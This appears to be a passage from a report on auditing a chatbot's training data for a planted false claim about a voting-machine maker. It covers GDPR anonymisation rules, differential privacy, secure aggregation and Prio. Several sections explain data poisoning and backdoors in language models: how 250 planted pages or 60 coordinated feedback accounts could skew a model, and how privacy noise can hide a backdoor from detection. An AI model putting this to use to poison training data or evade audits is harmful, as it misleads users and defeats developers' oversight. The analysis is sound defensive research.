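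Making the result anonymous doesn't avoid this either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a July draft, treat anonymisation as processing that needs its own legal basis. The EDPB presumes that the basis for the earlier processing also covers anonymisation that is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes.

An auditor can have legal duties even if it never sees the data. The EDPB notes that under a 2018 judgment about Facebook pages (C-210/16), an organisation that helps decide why and how to process personal data can be a joint controller without access to the data. A university that chooses the question and writes the program could well fit that description. It should therefore agree with the developer in advance on who informs users and who answers their requests.

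### Is the auditor's answer personal data?

Whether the answer that leaves the enclave is personal data can depend on who holds it. The main authority is *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which couldn't look up the codes. The SRB hadn't told the people who commented that Deloitte would receive anything.

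The Court held that the comments related to their authors, because they expressed personal opinions. But it also held that coded data may be anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anybody. The duty to inform people concerns their relationship with whoever collects the data, and it applies at the time of collection (Insurance World, 2025). The SRB therefore had to name Deloitte whether or not the comments were personal data for Deloitte.

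The chatbot developer's privacy notice should therefore mention outside auditors among the recipients of feedback, even if they will receive only codes.

The draft guidelines turn the ruling into a test of whether data are anonymous. Data pass if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about the same person, or infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fail on one point may still be anonymous, but the holder has to investigate further. The chance of identifying someone must be insignificant, but it needn't be zero.

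Totals can fail this test. In one of the EDPB's examples, a manager learns that everyone on a team answered a survey and that nobody gave a score above 3, which reveals that every member of the team is critical. Similarly, the statistic "all 3 annotators ranked the false claim above the correct answer" reveals how each of three workers the platform can name ranked the two. Two totals that are harmless on their own can also reveal information about one person when combined. If the university asks how many of the 60 accounts belong to the group, and then asks the same about 59 of them, the difference reveals whether the remaining account belongs to it.

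Applied to the voting-machine case, the draft suggests these results.

| What leaves the enclave | Personal data for the university? | Personal data for the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| "14 of the 40 domains are in the crawl" | No | No |
| The names of those 14 domains | Only those that lead to an individual | The same |
| "22 of the 60 accounts form one group" | Usually not | Possibly, if its own logs reveal which 22 |
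| The codes of those 22 accounts | Perhaps not, if it has no way to identify them and keeps them to itself | Yes, because it holds the key |
| "All 3 annotators ranked the claim first" | Probably not, if it can't find out who they are | Yes, if it can get their names |

The EDPB considers data personal, even for a holder who cannot identify the people concerned, if the holder is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to. So if the university plans to send the 22 account codes back so that the developer can suspend the accounts, it should treat the codes as personal data from the start. A university that only publishes totals has a stronger case that the codes are not personal data in its hands.

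An auditor's contractual promise not to identify anyone helps, but the EDPB gives it less weight than a legal ban. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. If the auditor works on the developer's behalf, the test is whether the developer can identify people. If it can, a firm that follows the developer's instructions would be handling personal data, even though an independent university with the same coded file might not be.

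The public consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy, so the details may still change.

### The proposed Article 25a

Article 25a, part of the Council of the EU's October 2026 negotiating position, would add the Court's approach to coded data to the GDPR. According to Cornelißen, the EDPB would also have to explain what adequate pseudonymisation and anonymisation look like in practice.

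The article would mostly make the law clearer, since the Court has already accepted the main principle. That could still help a university whose lawyers are reluctant to approve a project when they can cite only one judgment and a draft guideline. The developer, which holds the key, would keep all its duties. The article also wouldn't help an auditor who works on the developer's instructions, because under the Council's text the GDPR still applies to anyone who processes data on another's behalf.

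## Does differential privacy help the audit or hide the attacker?

A secure enclave keeps the auditor from reading the data, but the answers that leave it can still expose someone, as when two totals differ by a single account. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise, so that no result depends much on any one record. This can also protect a model against planted data, because each planted page is only one record. But the noise can hide the planted pages from an auditor.

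### How much one record can matter

Ma, Zhu and Hsu give the standard definition in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019). A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one item, and any set S of possible results:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

- **P** is a probability, which comes from the random noise in M.
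- **ε** (epsilon) limits how far one item can change the chance of any result. The number e is about 2.718.
- **δ** (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. It can be zero.

If δ is zero, adding or removing one item can multiply the chance of a result by at most e^ε, which is 1.65 when ε is 0.5 and about 22,000 when ε is 10. If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain blog is in the crawl, one answer with an ε of 0.5 can raise that to at most 62%. The limit is 88% with an ε of 2 and 99.995% with an ε of 10.

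The developer can add noise to the answers it gives an auditor, which leaves the data and the model unchanged. It can also add noise during training, which makes the model depend less on each training item.

### Counting the 250 pages

Suppose the auditor asks how many pages in the crawl contain the false claim, and the true answer is 250. The usual method adds Laplace noise to that count, a random number that is most often close to zero. The noise's scale, which sets how large it tends to be, is the most that one protected unit can change the count, divided by epsilon.

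If the protected unit is a document, removing one changes the count by 1. With an epsilon of 0.5, the scale of the noise is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The chance that the noise exceeds t in either direction is e^(−t/2), so the answer will be within 6 of the true count 95% of the time. The auditor might see a count of 247, which would make the campaign obvious.

If the protected unit is a person who may have written all 250 pages, the noise scale is 250 ÷ 0.5 = 500, and the noise will shift the count by more than 250 about 61% of the time. The count is then useless to the auditor, who would get an answer of 250 or more half the time if the campaign exists and 30% of the time if no page contains the claim.

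Differential privacy is supposed to make an audit's answer look much the same whether or not any one person's pages are in the data. If all of a campaign's pages come from one person, the answer should also look much the same with or without the campaign.

The developer can reduce the noise by capping contributions, for example by counting at most 10 pages from each person or site. The table shows what happens with an epsilon of 0.5.

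| Protected unit | Count before noise | Noise scale | Range of 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document | 250 | 2 | 244 to 256 |
| One site, capped at 10 pages; 40 sites with no more than 10 each | 250 | 20 | 190 to 310 |
| One person, capped at 10 pages; one author wrote them all | 10 | 20 | −50 to 70 |
| One person, capped at 250 pages; one author wrote them all | 250 | 500 | −1,248 to 1,748 |

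A cap therefore works well against a campaign by many people but badly against a campaign by one person. To cap pages per person, a developer has to know which pages share an author. Developers rarely know this about a web crawl, and finding out would mean building the kind of author index that data minimisation discourages.

Capping by site avoids that problem. If one person secretly runs all 40 sites, the count still includes all 250 pages, so the auditor can see the campaign. The operator's protection is much weaker, with an effective epsilon of 250 ÷ 20 = 12.5. That seems fair for someone who hid behind 40 sites, but an innocent journalist who writes for many sites would also lose protection.

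Accounts are easier because the developer can count each one once. If 60 accounts approved the claim, 95% of answers would fall between 54 and 66. If one person owns all 60, that person's protection is again weaker than the stated epsilon suggests.

### Can noisy answers show who did it?

Noisy counts are good for finding out what shaped the training data, for example how many pages contain the claim or in which month the number jumped. As for who shaped it, the counts can show that a group exists and roughly how big it is, but they are much worse for identifying its members.

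The auditor could ask for a separate count for each site. If the protected unit is a document, these counts together use no more epsilon than a single count, because each page belongs to only one site. This works fairly well for a list of 40 suspect sites averaging about 6 pages each, since noise alone would give a clean site a count of 6 or more only about 1 time in 40.

Without a list, the auditor would have to check every domain. If the crawl covers 50 million domains, noise alone would raise the counts of more than a million clean ones to 6 or above. To keep the expected number of false alarms below one, the auditor would have to ignore every domain with a count below about 35, and would miss the campaign.

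Each follow-up question also uses up some of the privacy protection. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons of successive answers add up, so 100 questions at 0.5 each make a total of 50. If the developer spreads a total of 0.5 over 100 questions, each answer has a noise scale of 200, and an error of several hundred pages would be normal. More refined accounting helps somewhat, but noisy answers are still more useful to an auditor with a few good questions than to one who is exploring.

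Noise can also give a dishonest developer an excuse. With a noise scale of 2, nobody would believe that chance had turned 250 into 3, but with a scale of 500 it would be plausible. If the parties use an enclave, the agreed program should generate the noise inside it, so the developer can't choose a convenient number.

### Training the model with noise

The standard method of private training, DP-SGD, changes how the model learns from each batch of examples:

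1. It calculates each example's gradient (its pull on the model's parameters) separately.
2. It shrinks any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no example can pull too hard.
3. It adds the gradients together, then adds random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. It divides by the batch size and updates the model.

CNIL lists differential privacy in training among the measures a developer can consider, but the original records still need protection. Staab and colleagues explain that this form of differential privacy relies on trusting everyone who handles the data before training. An auditor can still search the original records if the developer keeps them.

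Differential privacy's protection against poisoning follows from its definition. If one planted page can multiply the chance of a result by at most e^ε, then k pages can multiply it by at most e^(kε), because planting k pages is equivalent to changing the dataset one page at a time.

With an epsilon of 1, the 250 documents that were enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues could multiply the probability of any outcome by up to e^250, a number with 109 digits. This limit guarantees nothing, since no probability can exceed 100%. With an epsilon of 0.01, the limit is e^2.5, or about 12. If clean training had a 1% chance of producing a model that repeats the false claim, the 250 documents could raise that chance to about 12% at most. A delta above zero weakens the guarantee.

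### Does private training stop poisoning in practice?

An attack may still fail when the limit guarantees nothing. Ma and colleagues tested this in 2019 on simple statistical models. In one experiment with 317 data points and an epsilon of 0.1, altering 10 points achieved little, but the attacks got stronger as the number of altered points rose from 20 to 100. In another, altering the data for 100 of 1,598 wines pushed a model towards rating a poor wine highly. The attacks consistently did less damage than the theory allowed. Either differential privacy protects better than the theorem suggests, or a cleverer attacker could have done more.

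Later work hasn't settled whether differential privacy prevents backdoors. In *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023), Razmi, Lou and Xiong found that it depends on the training settings and on how many backdoored examples the attacker plants. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe several attempts to derive stronger guarantees from private training. One recent attempt, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026), obtains tighter guarantees than before and corrects an earlier calculation that had understated the effect of planting more examples. But its experiments use two datasets of small images, and certifying a result requires training many models, which no chatbot developer could afford.

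The evidence on language models is mixed. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), private fine-tuning with an epsilon of 4 completely stopped the attack but also removed more than half of the model's gains from fine-tuning. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the usual amount of noise didn't stop an attack on a small GPT-2 model, and enough noise to stop it made the model unusable. Both attacks try to extract secrets from the training data, so these results don't directly show whether private training would stop a chatbot from absorbing a false claim.

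### The cost in accuracy

The best-known language model pretrained with differential privacy is Google's VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), its epsilon is at most 2. The team tested about a million samples of its training data and found no sign that the model had memorised any of them. But VaultGemma answered 11.2% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. On an easy science test, they scored 51.8% and 71.3% respectively. The team considers VaultGemma about as useful overall as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

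VaultGemma's guarantee also protects only single sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a long page can count as several units. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately, so 250 short planted pages could become as many as 1,750 units. The guarantee is not meaningful for that many units, or for a person who has written hundreds of pages.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked models to write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, the software found support for 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% of Gemma 3's. Human checkers also found more unsupported claims in a sample from another model, fine-tuned with differential privacy, than in its ordinary counterpart's output.

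In a separate experiment, the team trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. With an epsilon of 13 or less, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 900 times during training. This seems promising as a defence against 250 planted pages, but the model would also fail to learn a true fact that appeared 900 times. The experiment used only about 30 facts, and private training works better on large datasets. VaultGemma clearly learned some facts at an epsilon of 2.

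Private training makes a model more likely to learn claims that the data repeat often, whether or not they are true, and a campaign can easily produce repetition. If 250 pages accuse the voting-machine maker of fraud and 3 pages correct them, the noise added during training is more likely to wipe out the correction than the accusation.

Differential privacy can harm fine-tuning even more. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) reports that private fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 maths problems reduced its accuracy by 67% to 91%, depending on the privacy settings. Training also took about 1.5 times as much memory and time.

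Private training could also make an audit harder. It limits each page's effect on the model, so influence scores would probably be lower and harder to tell apart. Publishers who put invisible marks in their documents need the model to reproduce those marks, which private training is designed to prevent. A privately trained model also makes more mistakes that nobody planted, so the auditor would have more false statements to explain.

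### When users add the noise themselves

In local differential privacy, each user's device adds noise to the data before sending it, so the company never receives the true answer. Google and Apple have used it to collect statistics. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, showed that users who send false data can distort the results much more under local differential privacy than they could without it.

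Suppose 10,000 users say whether a chatbot's answer was right. Each phone sends the true response 55% of the time and the opposite 45% of the time. Nobody can tell from one message what its sender thinks, but the developer can estimate the overall approval rate by correcting for the noise. It scores each yes as +1 and each no as −1, then divides the average score by 0.1, because true responses outnumber false ones by 10 percentage points.

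That division also magnifies the effect of cheating. If each phone sends its true answer with probability (1 + ε)/2, changing m of n messages from no to yes raises the estimated average by 2m/(εn). Here ε is 0.1, about half the usual privacy parameter. Changing 60 of 10,000 messages therefore raises the estimated average by 0.12, which raises the estimated approval rate by 6 percentage points. If 60 people had sincerely changed their minds, the rate would have risen by only 0.6 points.

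The developer would struggle to notice the attack. Random noise alone typically moves the estimate by about 5 points, and each false "yes" looks like a message that a phone following the protocol might send. The accounts don't have to misreport their opinions, since they can skip the step that adds noise.

The problem grows with the number of possible answers. If each user reports one word from a dictionary of 10,000 and epsilon is 1, manipulators who control roughly 1% of users can make the results worthless. Cheu and colleagues prove that better statistics can't fix this weakness in any method where each user sends a single message without further exchanges. They recommend checking that devices run the right software, or using cryptography so that noise is added only to the total. Researchers have since studied attacks on many other statistics. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially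 Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026), for example, covers counts of connections in social networks.

### Totals that hide each participant

Secure aggregation, one such use of cryptography, lets a developer learn a total without seeing what any participant contributed. In a toy version, a phone wants to report one thumbs-up, and everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The phone picks 17 at random for one server and sends 7 to another. The two numbers add up to 24, which leaves a remainder of 1, but neither server can learn the phone's report from its number alone. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all the phones, and combining the two sums gives the total number of thumbs-ups.

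In federated learning, secure aggregation hides each participant's changes to the shared model from the developer. This protects participants, because someone who sees an individual change may be able to work out what data produced it. But it also means the developer can't trace an attack by saving and scoring each participant's changes. CNIL recommends considering federated learning for privacy, but warns that a malicious participant could use it to poison the model.

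Differential privacy can make a backdoor harder to detect even when the developer sees each change. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the added noise weakens a backdoor but also hides it from detection software, and that coordinated attackers can exploit this. Every countermeasure they tried made the model less accurate or weakened privacy.

### Checking a number without seeing it

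Secure aggregation also lets participants cheat on the size of their contributions. In the toy version, a phone could send two numbers that add up to 20, and the servers would count 20 thumbs-ups from one account without detecting it.

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) solved this by having each phone send a proof that its hidden number is within the permitted range. The servers check the proof together without learning the number. For a survey with 434 yes-or-no questions, each submission took 26 milliseconds of computing time on the phone and under 2 milliseconds on the servers. In another test with five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a system using more conventional proofs was 267 times slower. Prio keeps contributions private as long as at least one server is honest, but the totals are reliable only if all of them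 are honest.

Two later systems, RoFL and EIFFeL, apply similar checks to federated learning. A participant can prove, for example, that its change to the model is below a size limit, which stops any one participant's change from outweighing everyone else's.

These proofs can't detect a false report that is in a valid form. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give the example of a car that can't report a speed of 100,000 km/h but can report the wrong speed. In the voting-machine case, 60 accounts could each send one valid thumbs-up. The proofs would ensure that they count as 60 and not as 600, which is an improvement on local differential privacy. But the developer still couldn't tell which accounts they were, or whether one person ran them all.

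A developer that wants to trace contributors later could keep encrypted copies of their contributions for a limited time and split the key between independent parties. Those parties would decrypt only the contributions needed for an investigation. This would give up some of the privacy that secure aggregation offers, and the developer would have to justify keeping the copies.

### Finding a fault without reading the data

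An investigator can sometimes learn what is wrong with hidden data by training a differentially private model on the data and reading its output. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets* (2019), using posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. They simulated a keyboard app with a bug that joined the first two words of 10% of sentences. The app's developers would notice a rise in unknown words but couldn't read anyone's messages to find out why.

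The team trained a model only on the unknown words, with an epsilon of 9.22. Before the bug, the words it was most likely to produce were technical terms such as "regex" and "xcode". Afterwards, they were "i have" and "i am", which revealed the bug. In a second experiment, the team trained separate image generators for users whose handwriting an app read well and users whose handwriting it read badly. By comparing the generated images, the team found that a fault had swapped black and white on half of the phones.

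An auditor could use the same approach to see what a suspicious group of accounts has been promoting, without opening their conversations. But these faults affected a large share of the data, whereas the 250 planted pages are about one in 12 million documents in a crawl of 3 billion. Augenstein and colleagues say that finding rare faults needs further research.

The auditor could make the campaign a larger share of the data by training only on feedback about the voting-machine maker. That might leave a few hundred users, far fewer than private training needs. For the image experiment, the team estimated that good privacy would require about 1,000 users in each training round, drawn from an app with 2 million users. With only a few hundred, the auditor would have to accept much weaker privacy or so much noise that the model would reveal little. Reading a small number of coded conversations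 would probably be more useful, and it might not expose people much more.
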